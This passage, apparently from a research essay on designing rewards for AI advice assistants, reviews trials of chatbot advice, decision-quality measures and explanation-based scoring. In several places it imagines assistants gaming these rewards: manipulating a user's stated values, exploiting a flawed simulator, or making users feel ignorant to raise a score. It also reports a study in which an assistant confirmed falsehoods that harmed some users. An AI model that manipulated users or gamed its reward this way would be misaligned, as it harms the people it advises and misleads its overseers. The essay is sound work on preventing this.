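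All of these results come from tasks with an answer key. The utility measure looks up the chosen television in a table of product facts, and the simulated outcome showed the grader whether the product met the requirement. The researchers had written the table, though the customer couldn't see it. Hiding it makes the task more like real advice, where people find out later what they should have known, but doesn't show how to score advice when there is no table. The nurse's pension and notice period could go into a table, and a simulation could usefully let her "discover" in her first month that her pension hadn't carried over. But a table couldn't include how satisfied she will be with the clinic.

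Her case would also need a much longer simulation. Liang and colleagues prove that stopping after N steps changes the comparison between two assistants by at most γ^(N+1) · R / (1 − γ), where R is the gap between the best and worst possible reward at one step. If γ is 0.9 and rewards run from 0 to 1, the total discounted reward is at most 10. Stopping after ten steps could then change the comparison by up to 3.1, and stopping after fifty by less than 0.05. One step is enough to check whether a television has 8K, but simulating a career takes many more, and the simulator could make an error at each one.

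### What happens when people get real advice

Without a table, a developer could wait and measure what happens to real users. *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial that did this for the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body. The researchers had 2,302 UK residents talk to GPT-4o for 20 minutes. Most discussed a problem with their health, career or relationships, while a control group discussed hobbies. The researchers contacted everyone again two to three weeks later.

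Among people who discussed a personal problem, 75.6% said they had followed the chatbot's advice, and more than 60% said so even when the advice was high-stakes. But 59.5% of the hobby group also reported following advice, so the 75.6% figure partly reflects how readily people say they followed advice.

Following the advice brought no lasting benefit over a chat about hobbies. Luettgau and colleagues combined questionnaires on mood, anxiety, depression and satisfaction into one well-being score. Right after the conversation, the advice groups scored 0.09 lower than the hobby group, perhaps because talking about a problem is less pleasant than talking about a hobby. At follow-up the difference was −0.02 (95% interval −0.07 to 0.04), and well-being had roughly returned to its starting level in both the advice and hobby groups. The trial had no group without a chatbot, so it can't rule out that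 both kinds of conversation did a little good or harm.

Participants who followed the advice improved by 0.11 more than those who didn't. In the hobby group, the corresponding difference was 0.17. Most likely, people who are ready to change something both follow suggestions and feel better later, or some people give encouraging answers to every question. A developer who rewarded the assistant whenever a user followed its advice and then felt better would mostly be rewarding it for having users like these.

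In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026) measured a decision rather than a feeling. Participants entered a lottery for £97 and decided how much of the prize they would give to a malaria charity. Some first discussed the decision with ChatGPT-5.5, some with another participant, and some with nobody. The results cover 572 people, including the human advisers.

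| Adviser | Average donation | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-5.5 | £25.8 | £21.9 to £29.7 |
| Another participant | £28.3 | £24.5 to £32.2 |
| Nobody | £30.4 | £26.2 to £34.5 |

None of the differences was statistically significant. The experiment can't exclude a moderate effect, since the results for ChatGPT compared with no adviser are compatible with anything from about £10 less to £1 more. But participants judged the AI adviser much more trustworthy and convincing than the human one, by about 0.9 standard deviations on each measure. Training on those ratings would strongly favour a style of advice that had no detectable effect on what people did.

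A more basic problem with using the donation to measure advice is that nobody can say what the right amount is. If the chatbot had doubled donations, that would have shown that it influenced people, but someone would still have had to decide whether the influence was good.

In *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), participants noticed when a chatbot was personalised, but it made no difference to how useful they found the chatbot, how much they regretted what they had shared or decided, or how capable they felt of handling their lives. The study had 992 people discuss their relationships with a chatbot on five consecutive days. One group's chatbot had summaries of earlier conversations, another's had a summary of a long personal questionnaire, and a third's had no information about its user.

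Willingness to take the advice was initially lower with the personalised chatbots, by 0.35 to 0.41 standard deviations, and rose over the five days in every group. Ratings of the chatbot's competence and usefulness rose too. Some of this may be plain familiarity. A reward for advice taken would then increase with each visit, even if the advice on Friday was no better than on Monday. (Luettgau and colleagues did find small benefits of personalisation, with 77.7% following the advice against 73.6%, and slightly higher well-being at follow-up.)

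Advice can have measurable effects when a conversation targets one problem. In *Can AI Help You Get Over Your Breakup?*, Menzel, Schimpf and Bohné (2026) randomly assigned 254 adults to one session with a chatbot or to a survey alone. The chatbot asked about the breakup, picked out a painful belief such as "I'm not good enough", and helped the user question it. After a week, distress had fallen by 0.70 standard deviations more in the chatbot group than in the survey group, a large effect. After about a month, the difference had shrunk to 0.26 standard deviations.

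The size of such effects depends heavily on what the comparison group does. In *AI-Assisted Goal Setting Improves Goal Progress Through Social Accountability*, Schimpf, Voigt and Bohné (2026) randomised 517 employed adults to test an AI career coach and analysed results from 323 of them. Two weeks later, people who had set goals with the coach reported more progress than people who had only typed in their goals (3.45 against 3.02 on a seven-point scale, or 0.33 standard deviations). Their advantage over people who had answered written questions on the same topics was only 0.08 standard deviations and could easily be chance. The breakup trial had no such comparison group, so part of its effect may come from spending 20 minutes thinking about the relationship.

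### Luck, delay and small effects

Suppose the nurse studies both contracts, talks to people at the clinic, and moves. Six months later the clinic loses its funding and closes. Another nurse signs without reading anything and happens to get a good manager. An outcome reward penalises the assistant in the first case and rewards it in the second. A grader could instead judge each decision by what the nurse knew and cared about when she made it.

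Luck averages out over many users, and a calculation shows how many. Suppose a developer randomly gives users one of two versions of an assistant and wants to detect a difference of d standard deviations in some outcome. With the usual 5% threshold and an 80% chance of detecting the difference, each group needs

n = 2(1.96 + 0.84)² / d²

The 1.96 comes from the 5% threshold and the 0.84 from the 80% chance. If d is 0.1, this gives 15.7 / 0.01, or about 1,570 users in each group. Halving the effect quadruples the number. Applied to the effects above, the formula gives:

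| Effect | Standard deviations | Users per group |
|---|---|---|
| Breakup chatbot after a week | 0.70 | 32 |
| Career coach against no support | 0.33 | 144 |
| Breakup chatbot after a month | 0.26 | 232 |
| A small effect | 0.10 | 1,570 |
| Career coach against written questions | 0.08 | 2,450 |

The upper rows of the table compare using a chatbot with getting no support. Training has to compare two replies from almost the same assistant, so the relevant effects are probably as small as those near the bottom of the table, or smaller. Suppose one reply improves outcomes by 0.1 standard deviations more than the other, and a developer gives each reply to one user. The user who got the better reply will do better only 52.8% of the time, assuming outcomes follow a bell curve.

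A developer can reduce the noise by adjusting for how users were doing before the conversation. If scores before and after have a correlation of 0.7, the number of users needed falls by about half, to 800 per group. This works for distress or well-being, which can be measured before the conversation, but not for the nurse's satisfaction with a job she hasn't started.

A company with hundreds of millions of users could reach these numbers, and reinforcement learning adds up many weak signals, so it doesn't need each comparison to be statistically significant. Noise alone therefore doesn't rule out outcome rewards, but it makes them a much weaker training signal than a program that checks a sum. They are also expensive to collect, because someone has to ask each user again weeks later. Many users won't answer; even in a paid study, Menzel and colleagues lost a third of their participants within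 a week. If satisfied users reply more or less often than unhappy ones, the average will be wrong no matter how many people reply.

Outcomes can also take too long to measure. A week was enough to see distress fall after a breakup, but it may take years to judge a career move fairly, and by then the developer will have replaced the assistant that gave the advice. Measuring sooner makes the outcome more like an immediate rating. The breakup chatbot looked almost three times as effective after a week as it did after a month.

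As with the fraction problems, rewarding improvement alone would give the assistant too much credit. In Menzel and colleagues' trial, distress scores in the chatbot group had fallen by 9.84 points after a month, but they had also fallen by 7.26 points in the group that only completed surveys, because people recover from breakups over time. Nearly three-quarters of the improvement would probably have happened anyway, and outside a trial there is no second group to compare against.

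Users' later ratings of how things turned out can also miss harm that they don't recognise. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude, looking for ones that could distort a user's beliefs or replace the user's own judgement. Severe cases were rare. In one group of about 50, people had sent messages drafted by the assistant to partners or relatives and often regretted it at once. In another group of about 50, people had come to believe elaborate falsehoods that the assistant had confirmed, and some had ended relationships or lost money as a result. Most of them still believed the falsehoods and would probably thank the assistant again, so a later rating would reveal the harm only in the first group.

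### Averaging over simulated outcomes

A simulator seems to solve several of these problems. It can simulate the nurse's move to the clinic thousands of times, with good managers and bad ones, and average the results, so that one unlucky closure hardly affects the average. It can also simulate her staying at the hospital, which supplies the missing comparison. This takes minutes rather than years, and the developer doesn't have to experiment on people's careers.

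Averaging reduces chance variation but not systematic error. Suppose nurses like her would really rate their working lives at 0.60 on average if they stayed and 0.50 if they moved, with a standard deviation of 1. With 10,000 simulated lives for each choice, chance would shift the estimated difference by only about 0.014. But if the simulator overrates life in private clinics by 0.2, it will score moving at 0.70 and staying at 0.60, and further runs will make the developer more certain of the wrong ranking. An assistant trained on these scores would learn to recommend the clinic. It might also learn to find other options that the simulator overrates.

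The simulator therefore needs estimates of how likely each outcome is, how the nurse will act after the conversation, and how much she will care about each result. Liang and colleagues could supply all of this for their shoppers. The table contained the facts about each product, and the prompt stated what the customer required. To check the simulated behaviour, they had 30 people work through each of ten scenarios, and the model's choices matched theirs 95% of the time. For the nurse, the simulator would have to estimate how much she will miss emergency work after two years. An estimate based on the average nurse would replace her values with other people's, and one based on the simulator's own assumptions about a good career would make those assumptions the answer key.

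Even a perfect simulator would help little in the tenant's case. Her vote will almost certainly not decide whether the town adopts rent control, so the simulated future is nearly the same whichever way she votes. Scoring the effects of rent control instead would mean taking a side in the dispute over whose interests should count for more.

### Good outcomes without understanding

Even a perfectly measured outcome wouldn't show that the user had understood anything. The shopper who needed an 8K television gets a utility of 1 from buying set C. The chatbot can just say "Buy C," or it can also explain that A and C both have 8K, that B's listing doesn't mention resolution, and that C is the cheaper of the two suitable sets. Both replies lead to the same true utility if the shopper buys C. If anything, the short reply has an advantage, because a longer one gives the shopper more chances to get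 confused.

The trials of real advice have the same limitation. Schimpf and colleagues examined why the career coach might help more than written questions. They found that the coach made participants feel more accountable for their progress, and they linked this feeling to the progress participants reported. The coach didn't help participants choose goals that fitted their interests and values any better. Feeling accountable can help someone who already knows what to do, but it is different from understanding. The breakup chatbot reduced distress by helping people reinterpret what had happened. Menzel and colleagues didn't measure whether the new interpretations were more accurate, and a comforting but mistaken one might have reduced distress just as well.

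Whether a user follows advice is even weaker evidence of understanding. One nurse might resign because the assistant told her to, without being able to give a reason. Another might understand the clinic's offer thoroughly but reject the assistant's recommendation because she would miss the emergency ward. Rewarding the assistant when users follow its advice favours the first conversation, although the second nurse is better prepared to explain her choice or to revise it if the clinic changes its terms.

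The developer could detect the difference with a small change to the shopping task. After the conversation, the developer could tell the customer that C has sold out and ask what they would buy now. A customer who had understood the explanation would choose A, or decide that $1,860 is too much and leave, while one who had only heard "Buy C" would have to guess.

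## Judging a decision by whether it was informed and fits the user's values

The nurse whose new clinic closed could still have made a good decision, if she was well informed and the job suited her values. A decision is called values-concordant when it fits what the person says matters to them. Medical researchers and political scientists have tried for decades to measure such decisions, because patients and voters often face choices with no answer key.

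### Why outcomes mislead graders

*Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation* (Baron and Hershey, 1988) describes a 55-year-old man with a painful heart condition. An operation would relieve the pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients die from it. If patients who survive the operation live to 70 on average, he can expect 0.92 × 15 = 13.8 more years with it and 10 without it. Many people would reasonably accept those odds, and eight in every hundred who did would die. Their decisions were no worse than those of the other 92, because they all had the same information.

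Baron and Hershey gave this case and 14 other medical cases to 20 students, who rated the quality of the thinking from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). When a physician chose the heart operation and it succeeded, the average rating was 0.85. When the patient died, it was −0.05. Across all pairs of cases that differed only in outcome, success added 0.70 points. The researchers asked the last eight students whether outcomes should count. Seven said no, but they had also rated the successful decisions higher. The sample was small, but *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (2023), a preregistered replication with 692 people, found the effect again.

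Another of their experiments shows that outcomes can make people prefer the worse decision-maker. Students imagined a classmate drawing cards on behalf of them both, with $20 each for a red card. One deck was half red, and nobody knew the mix in the other. The classmate drew from the unknown deck, put the card back, and switched to the half-red deck for the second draw. A black card suggests that the unknown deck has few red cards, so switching makes sense after a black card but not after a red one. Of the 29 students whose classmate switched after a red card and won again, 13 became more willing to let the classmate choose again and one became less willing. Of the 29 whose classmate switched after a black card and lost again, three became more willing and 12 became less willing.

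Baron and Hershey accept that outcomes are fair evidence when a judge doesn't know what the decision-maker knew, or when similar decisions recur. A developer who sees hundreds of private clinics close should add the risk of closure to the facts a nurse ought to know. But a grader judging one nurse's decision shouldn't see how it turned out, whereas graders in hindsight simulation do.

### How medicine scores a choice with no right answer

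Whether to take a screening test depends partly on what a person wants to know and what they would do about it. *Operationalizing and Measuring Informed Choice in Health Care* (Sprosen, Re and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to score such choices that Marteau, Dormandy and Michie proposed in 2001. People answer eight multiple-choice questions about the test and rate their attitude towards having it on four seven-point scales. Researchers then record whether each person takes the test. A choice counts as informed if the person has good knowledge of the test and either takes it with a positive attitude towards having it or declines it with a negative one.

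The result depends heavily on the cut-offs. Good knowledge means more than 4 points, and a positive attitude means more than 22 out of 28. Someone who scores 21 for attitude has averaged 5.25 on a seven-point scale, which is clearly favourable, but the measure classes her attitude as negative. If she takes the test, it classes her choice as conflicting with her values.

Later studies treat the knowledge cut-off differently. *Personalised informed choice on evidence and controversy on mammography screening* requires eight right answers out of 13. *Evaluator-blinded trial evaluating nurse-led immunotherapy DEcision Coaching*, a study plan for people with multiple sclerosis, uses the score that the top 30% of patients reach at the start, so about 70% are classed as uninformed at that point however much they know. *Effectiveness of a decision aid for colorectal cancer screening* avoids cut-offs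 by reporting knowledge and attitudes separately.

People can also make choices that match their attitudes without thinking the choices through. In *Attitude, knowledge and informed choice towards prenatal screening for Down Syndrome*, 217 of 275 women had a positive attitude towards the test and two had a negative one. The choices of 188 women matched their attitudes, but 217 would have matched if all 275 had accepted the test, so an assistant that pushed everyone to accept would have improved the score. *Informed choice and routinization of the second-trimester anomaly scan*, a Dutch study of a scan in pregnancy, adds deliberation as a further component to try to deal with unthinking choices.

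Decision-quality instruments ask about specific goals instead of a general attitude. Sepucha, Stacey and colleagues (2011), in *Decision quality instrument for treatment of hip and knee osteoarthritis*, tested one for people deciding whether to have a joint replaced. It has eight knowledge questions, such as how long recovery takes, and asks patients to rate seven goals from 0 to 10. To find out which treatment goes with which goals, the researchers surveyed 382 patients who had already decided, 235 of whom had had surgery. They then fitted a logistic regression, which has this form:

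P(surgery) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(a + Σ b_i · g_i)))

Here g_i is the patient's rating of goal i, b_i is the weight of that goal, and a covers everything else in the model, such as whether the problem is in the hip or the knee. A patient's treatment matches their goals if they had surgery and P is above 0.5, or if they had no surgery and P is 0.5 or less. Each extra point for the goal of not being limited in one's activities multiplied the odds of surgery by 1.58, and each extra point for avoiding surgery multiplied them by 0.81. Someone who rates avoiding surgery at 8 therefore has about 28% of the odds of surgery of an otherwise identical patient who rates it at 2.

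By this rule, 73% of patients had a treatment that matched their goals. Counting surgery as the match for every patient would have given 62%, so taking goals into account raised the figure only a little. Patients with a match were more confident in their decision (8.7 versus 8.0 out of 10) and more often said they would definitely make it again (68% versus 52%).

The main weakness is that the weights come from the treatments people received. If the surgeons in the sample operated too readily, the regression would build that habit into the weights, and patients who went along with it would count as well matched. The weights are also the same for everybody, although Sepucha and colleagues acknowledge that individuals may weigh their goals differently. Knee patients had about a third of the odds of surgery of hip patients with identical goals, so two people who want the same things can get different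 verdicts. A developer who fitted such a model to the jobs nurses take would be using other nurses' behaviour as the answer key.

Asking patients which treatment they prefer is simpler. Pedersen, Lindberg-Larsen and colleagues (2026) did so in *Effect of an in-consult patient decision aid on decisional quality and involvement*, a Danish trial with 581 patients and 20 surgeons. Half of the surgeons worked through a booklet about the options with each patient, and the others held their usual consultations. A decision counted as good if the patient scored above 60% on five knowledge questions and received the treatment they preferred. The share of good decisions was 43% with the booklet and 44% without it. Unsure patients were counted as not receiving their preferred treatment, although being unsure may be a sensible response to a close choice.

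### What decision aids achieve

The Danish booklet is a patient decision aid, a tool that sets out the benefits and harms of each option and helps people work out what matters to them. *Decision aids for people facing health treatment or screening decisions* (2024), a review by the medical evidence organisation Cochrane, covers 209 randomised trials with 107,698 participants.

| Outcome | Effect compared with usual care | 95% interval | Trials |
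|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge (out of 100) | 11.90 points higher | 10.60 to 13.19 | 107 |
| Choice fits informed values | 1.75 times as likely | 1.44 to 2.13 | 21 |
| Indecision about personal values | 7.86 points lower | 6.02 to 9.69 lower | 55 |
| Regret about the decision | 1.23 points lower | 3.05 lower to 0.59 higher | 22 |

If 20% of people made an informed choice that fitted their values under usual care, a ratio of 1.75 would raise the share to 35%. The reviewers have high certainty in the results for knowledge and regret, and moderate certainty in the result for fit. Far fewer trials measured fit than measured knowledge. Sprosen and colleagues found the same imbalance across 16 earlier reviews, and those reviews had no agreed definition of an informed choice either.

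Decision aids improved people's knowledge and probably the fit between their choices and their values, but they did not reduce regret. Regret also depends on luck and on how people feel about the option they gave up, which helps explain this result. A developer who trained an assistant on users' later regret would have given it almost no reward for these improvements.

People's sense of being clear about their values may also be a poor guide to whether their choices fit those values. *Use of Adaptive Conjoint Analysis–Based Values Clarification in a Patient Decision Aid* tested an exercise that helped people weigh surgery against a form of radiotherapy. Their hypothetical choices fitted their values better, but they did not feel clearer about those values. The evidence is weak because the researchers devised their measure of fit after collecting the data.

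### What a fully informed voter would choose

In 1997 the political scientists Richard Lau and David Redlawsk called a vote correct if the person would have voted the same way with full information. A socialist and a conservative can therefore both vote correctly for different candidates. *An Exploration of Correct Voting in Recent U.S. Presidential Elections* (Lau, Andersen and Redlawsk, 2008) explains two ways to find out whether a vote was correct.

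The most direct way to judge a vote is to let the voter judge it. After voting in a mock primary, people received complete information about two of the candidates and could change their vote. About two-thirds kept it. According to *Richard Lau*, a Rutgers University profile, one of the two was the person's own choice and the other was a rival with similar views, picked by the computer to make the test harder. The researchers also encouraged people to switch if the information warranted it; otherwise, some might have kept a bad choice to appear consistent.

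The other way needs only a survey. In simplified form, each candidate c gets a score:

score(c) = Σ w_i · match(voter's view on issue i, position of c on issue i)

The voter supplies the views and the weights w_i, and experts judge where the candidates stand. The correct vote is for the candidate with the highest score. In the mock election, this calculation matched people's own verdicts in about 74% of cases, so it would misjudge many individual voters even if it worked well on average. Applied to five American presidential elections between 1972 and 1988, it gave an estimate of about 75% correct votes, compared with 50% for a coin flip between two candidates. Using another method, Bartels similarly found in *How smart is the American voter?* that actual choices were about halfway between fully informed ones and coin flips.

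The calculation works less well for the tenant's referendum vote. Experts can usually say where a candidate stands, but whether a vote for rent control fits her priorities depends on what the policy would do. If she cares most about people looking for a home, she needs to know how far a cap would shrink the supply, and researchers haven't settled that. A grader could check only whether her vote is consistent with her priorities and with what she now believes about supply. It could also give her full briefings from both campaigns and see whether she keeps her vote, which would need no expert verdict but would take far more of her time.

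### Scoring the nurse's decision

A developer could combine these methods into a reward for the job offer. Before seeing any advice, the nurse lists on a questionnaire what matters to her in a job and divides 100 points among her answers. She also rates concrete possibilities from 0 to 10, for example giving 8 to a 20-minute commute and 3 to a 50-minute one. The grader then looks up what each job offers.

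| What matters to her | Weight | Clinic | Hospital |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay | 0.20 | 8 | 5 |
| Regular hours | 0.20 | 9 | 3 |
| Short commute | 0.20 | 3 | 8 |
| Emergency work | 0.40 | 0 | 9 |
| Weighted total (V) | | 4.0 | 6.8 |

After the conversation, she takes a short test on the material facts and says which job she will choose. Her score is

S = k · [1 − (V(best) − V(chosen)) / 10]

where k is the share of the facts she gets right and the part in brackets is the fit. Because the formula multiplies the two, a lucky choice can't make up for ignorance. It also needs no cut-offs, and when two jobs are almost equally good for her, she loses almost nothing by choosing either.

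Suppose she first prefers the clinic because she thinks its walk-in room treats emergencies, and she knows two of the five material facts. Her fit is 1 − 2.8/10 = 0.72, and her score is 0.4 × 0.72 = 0.29. The assistant suggests asking the clinic what the walk-in room is for, and she learns that it only gives vaccinations. She now gets all five facts right and decides to stay at the hospital, so her score rises to 1. The reward would be this rise minus the average rise among similar nurses who had no assistant. In this case the higher score reflects a real improvement, because she corrected a mistake that would have led her to give up the work she enjoys most.

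The score can also be misleading when the questionnaire misses something the user cares about. Suppose it asked about the features of each job, and the nurse didn't think to mention a ward manager who humiliates her. Halfway through the conversation, the assistant asks what a bad week at the hospital is like, and she describes him. She takes the clinic job with all the facts right, and her decision scores 0.72. If the assistant had recited the facts and never asked, she would have stayed at the hospital and her decision would have received a perfect score. Had she given 40 of her 100 points to getting away from him, and rated the clinic 10 and the hospital 0 on that feature, the clinic would have come out ahead, 6.4 to 4.1.

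Under this formula, the assistant can also gain more from teaching her facts than from helping her choose. Picking the worse job lowers her score by only 0.28, while getting every fact wrong lowers it to 0. Stretching the scale so that the worse job always scores 0 would fix this, but then she would score 0 even for picking the slightly worse of two nearly equal jobs.

### When the conversation changes what she values

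If the questionnaire came after the advice, the assistant could earn full marks whichever job it recommended. It could dwell on night shifts and describe emergency work as something people grow out of. Suppose she then cuts her weight for emergency work from 40 points to 10 and divides the rest equally among the other three. The clinic now scores 6.0 and the hospital 5.7, so moving counts as a perfect fit. The clinic ranks higher whenever emergency work gets less than about 13 points.

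The Danish trial shows how hard such influence is to detect. Pedersen and colleagues asked patients for their preferred treatment a week after the consultation, when 65% of those who had gone through the booklet wanted surgery, compared with 76% of the others. The booklet may have helped some people see that they didn't need an operation, or the surgeons who used it may have talked some people out of one. In either case, a patient who had come to prefer what the surgeon recommended would count as matched after receiving it. (With only ten surgeons in each group, differences between the surgeons or their patients could also explain the gap.)

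The problem would remain even if no assistant tried to manipulate anyone. Many people facing a new kind of decision haven't settled how much each consideration matters to them, and helping them decide this is part of good advice. The Cochrane review treats less indecision about personal values as a benefit of decision aids. An assistant that didn't change how much weight the nurse gave each consideration might have helped her very little.

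Collecting the weights beforehand, as in the job example, prevents the assistant from influencing them, but it also treats her first answers as final. Suppose that while talking about the past year she realises that emergency shifts are what keep her awake at night, so she cuts their weight to 10 points. She moves to the clinic knowing all the facts, yet her decision scores 0.72 by her old weights. An assistant trained on such scores would learn to hold people to what they wrote on the form and to avoid questions that might make them reconsider.

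A developer could instead ask for the weights again a month later, when the effect of a persuasive conversation may have faded. But people's answers also drift for other reasons. When some of Sepucha and colleagues' patients rated their goals again after four to six weeks, the reliability of the ratings, where 1 means perfect agreement, was 0.81 for relieving pain but only 0.55 for avoiding a long recovery. People may also adjust their values to fit what they have done. About a year after deciding, patients who had had surgery rated the importance of avoiding it at 3.9, while those who hadn't rated it at 6.7. The gap could reflect their original reasons or later justifications. If the nurse moves to the clinic and tells herself that she never liked emergencies much, her later answers will make the assistant seem to have been right.

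An interviewer who doesn't know what the assistant recommended could ask the questions instead, and so couldn't word them to favour that recommendation. This doesn't help if the nurse has already adopted the assistant's view, and the interviewer may influence her too. A second model from the same developer would be cheaper, but it might have the same biases as the assistant about what makes a good career.

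Combining the methods helps a little. The developer could collect weights before the advice and again a month later, and score only the decisions that get the same verdict from both sets. That would avoid an unfair score in the case of the nurse who changed her mind for good reasons, but it would discard many of the conversations that mattered most. An assistant could also avoid a low score by changing the user's weights until the two verdicts disagreed.

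A randomised trial could show what causes the changes. Some nurses would get only the two contracts and a neutral list of questions, and others would talk to the assistant. If both groups reduced the weight they gave emergency work by the same amount, the cause would probably be the information or the time spent thinking. If only the nurses who used the assistant reduced it, something in the conversation was responsible, but that could be pressure or a good question missing from the list.

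A grader can't tell from a single user's numbers whether a decision fits that user's values. Two nurses might both cut the weight they give emergency work from 40 points to 10, one because she remembered her sleepless nights and the other because the assistant called it a job for the young. Their weights, choices and test results would be the same. To tell them apart, the grader would have to ask each nurse why she changed her mind.

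## Asking users to explain their reasoning

Unlike most of the probes so far, asking the two nurses why they changed their minds gives them no answers to choose from. When the tenant has to say whether a fact bears on the supply of homes or on the protection of tenants, the question includes both possible answers, so she can match "sold" to "supply" without knowing why a rent cap would lead an owner to sell. If she has to explain what the cap would do to her town, she must find the steps herself, and a missing step will be visible in her explanation.

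### The illusion of explanatory depth

People often notice that a step is missing only when they try to explain. They believe they can explain how something works in more detail than they really can, which the psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil named the illusion of explanatory depth in 2002. *Understanding, fast and shallow* describes their procedure. Participants rated from 1 to 7 how well they understood 48 things, such as zippers and can openers. They then wrote step-by-step explanations of four of them, answered a question that required knowing the mechanism, read an expert's explanation and rated themselves again. Ratings were lower after people explained than before. People overestimated their understanding more for mechanisms than for facts (such as capital cities), film plots or procedures (such as cooking pasta).

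AI assistants could strengthen the illusion. *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* suggests that people may mistake information they can easily get from a search engine or an AI for their own knowledge. A user who has just read a clear reply could make this mistake, so the reply should be off the screen before they explain anything.

The wording of the request also matters. As *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* points out, "How does this work?" can mean how to operate a device or how its parts produce the result. If a grader asks the tenant how rent control works, she may reply that the council sets a maximum yearly increase and that tenants can complain if a landlord exceeds it. That is correct but leaves out the effects her vote depends on. It would be better to ask her to describe, step by step, what owners and builders would do after the cap takes effect,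 and who would gain or lose.

*Political Extremism Is Supported by an Illusion of Understanding* (Fernbach, Rogers and colleagues, 2013) extended the idea to politics. In its first experiment, 198 US residents rated their understanding of six policies, including a flat tax and a cap-and-trade system for carbon emissions. After they explained how two of the policies worked, their average rating fell from 3.82 to 3.45 out of 7. Among the 87 people who gave their positions both before and after explaining, the average distance from neutral also fell, from 1.41 to 1.28 on a scale from 0 to 3.

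A second experiment, with 112 people, compared explaining how a policy works with listing reasons for one's position on it. Self-rated understanding fell more after explaining, and only the people who explained became more moderate. Fernbach and colleagues suggest that reasons can draw on values, hearsay and general principles, which require little knowledge. In a third experiment, 92 people could donate a 20-cent bonus to a campaign group. Among those with the strongest initial views, people who had explained the policy were less likely to donate than people who had listed reasons.

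The finding that explaining a policy moderates people's positions has replicated poorly. *Asking People to Explain Complex Policies Does Not Increase Political Moderation* reports three preregistered replications with 306, 405 and 343 people. Participants again rated their understanding lower after explaining, but none of the key effects was statistically significant. According to a summary by FORRT, which tracks replications, *Puncturing the Knowledge Illusion Does Not Reduce Policy and Political Extremism* (Walker, Zhang and Cheng, 2024) found more extreme positions when people articulated their understanding. A developer therefore can't treat moderation as a sign of understanding.

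The fall in self-rated understanding is more reliable, but it doesn't measure understanding of the topic either. Meyers, Gretton and colleagues (2023), in *Broad effects of shallow understanding*, had 240 people rate their knowledge of six devices, explain one, and rate all six again. Ratings fell for the device they had explained and for the other five. Across three experiments, trying to explain one thing, such as a zipper, made people less sure they understood unrelated things, such as how snow forms. An assistant could raise a score based on this fall just by making users feel ignorant, so the grader has to mark the explanation itself.

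### From teach-back to a reward

Health care already uses a routine called teach-back to check explanations. A doctor or nurse asks the patient to say in their own words what they will do, such as how they will take a new medicine. If the patient forgets to mention taking the tablets with food, the clinician explains again in a different way and asks again. Clinicians usually present this as a check on how well they explained, not as a test of the patient. A reward would likewise assess the assistant, since a poor explanation by the user would lower the assistant's score.

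In teach-back, a patient explains the instructions in their own words, and the grader can usually check the explanation against the dose and schedule on the prescription. There is no answer key for the tenant's vote, so the grader has to judge how coherent her explanation is.

After the conversation, the user can no longer see the transcript and has a few minutes to say what they think or have decided, and how they got there. The grader asks one follow-up question, raising an objection the explanation hasn't dealt with. The grader then changes one fact that bears on the user's main reason, and the user says what follows in the changed case. For example, if a nurse chose to stay at a hospital rather than move to a clinic because of the emergency work, the changed case might be that the clinic opens an emergency room.

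The grader gives up to three marks for each of four things:

- **Links (L):** whether the reasons would support the conclusion if they were true.
- **Objections (O):** whether the user answers the objection, or accepts it and adjusts.
- **Uncertainty (U):** whether the user says which claims are uncertain and how much depends on them.
- **Changed case (C):** whether the new answer takes account of the altered fact.

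The score is the share of marks earned:

S = (L + O + U + C) / 12

The reward is the gain in S over comparable people who spent the same time without the assistant. The user's conclusion earns no marks, though it can still sway the grader. A reason that rests on a mistake about the proposal's text earns no link mark, because the grader can check the text. If a reason rests on a claim that researchers dispute, the grader considers only what would follow if the claim were true.

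### One rent-control explanation, marked twice

Suppose the tenant writes:

> I'm voting against. If owners can't raise rents, some will sell their flats, so there'll be fewer to rent. That hurts people looking for a place, and I care most about them. Tenants who stay put would gain. I don't know how many owners would sell.

The assistant had told her much the same thing, so she may be repeating it, or she may have thought it over and agreed. In either case, her text earns three marks for links. It earns two for uncertainty because she names an important unknown but doesn't say how it would affect her vote.

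The objection in the follow-up question is that a sold flat doesn't vanish, because the buyer can live in it. In the changed case, the proposal also bars owners from taking rented flats off the rental market while the cap applies.

If she is only repeating the assistant, she might answer the objection by saying that most experts think rent control reduces supply. In the changed case, she would still vote against it "because owners will sell and there'll be fewer flats to rent", without noticing that the new rule blocks a step in her reasoning.

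If she has followed the reasoning, she might reply that the people she has in mind couldn't buy the homes because they don't have a deposit. In the changed case, she sees that her main worry has gone. Builders might still put up fewer new flats, but she doubts this would outweigh the benefit to tenants, so she now leans towards voting for the proposal.

| | Repeating | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Links | 3 | 3 |
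| Uncertainty | 2 | 2 |
| Objection | 0 | 3 |
| Changed case | 0 | 3 |
| Total out of 12 | 5 | 11 |

She can earn the last three marks without changing her vote, for example by saying that she still opposes the cap because new flats matter most to her and the rule does nothing to encourage building.

Repetition still earns 5 of the 12 marks. A developer could reduce this by multiplying the share of marks earned on the first three items by the share earned on the changed case. The repeated explanation would then score 5/9 × 0 = 0, and the reasoned one 8/9 × 1 = 0.89. But one badly chosen case could give a score of zero to someone who understood the issue well. Using two or three changed cases would be fairer but would take more of the user's time.

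### Marking students' climate decisions

Gousopoulos (2026), in *Can AI-Assisted Inquiry Enhance Students' Decision-Making Skills in Socio-Scientific Issues?*, scored students' reasoning but not their conclusions. The 270 secondary-school students considered how a community should respond to worsening climate impacts, a question with no single right answer. They completed worksheets alone before and after a series of lessons. Markers scored each of seven steps from 1 to 4, for a total between 7 and 28. The steps were defining the problem, analysing data, considering the people affected, generating options, comparing them, planning how to carry one out, and planning how to monitor and adapt it.

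One group investigated the question with an AI assistant that asked for evidence, raised counter-arguments and refused to decide for them. A second group investigated it with printed questions and a teacher's help. The third group had ordinary teacher-led lessons on the same content.

| Group | Before | After | Gain | Step scores that rose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inquiry with AI | 12.29 | 18.28 | 5.99 | 68% |
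| Inquiry without AI | 12.70 | 17.33 | 4.63 | 55% |
| Teacher-led lessons | 12.29 | 14.88 | 2.59 | 33% |

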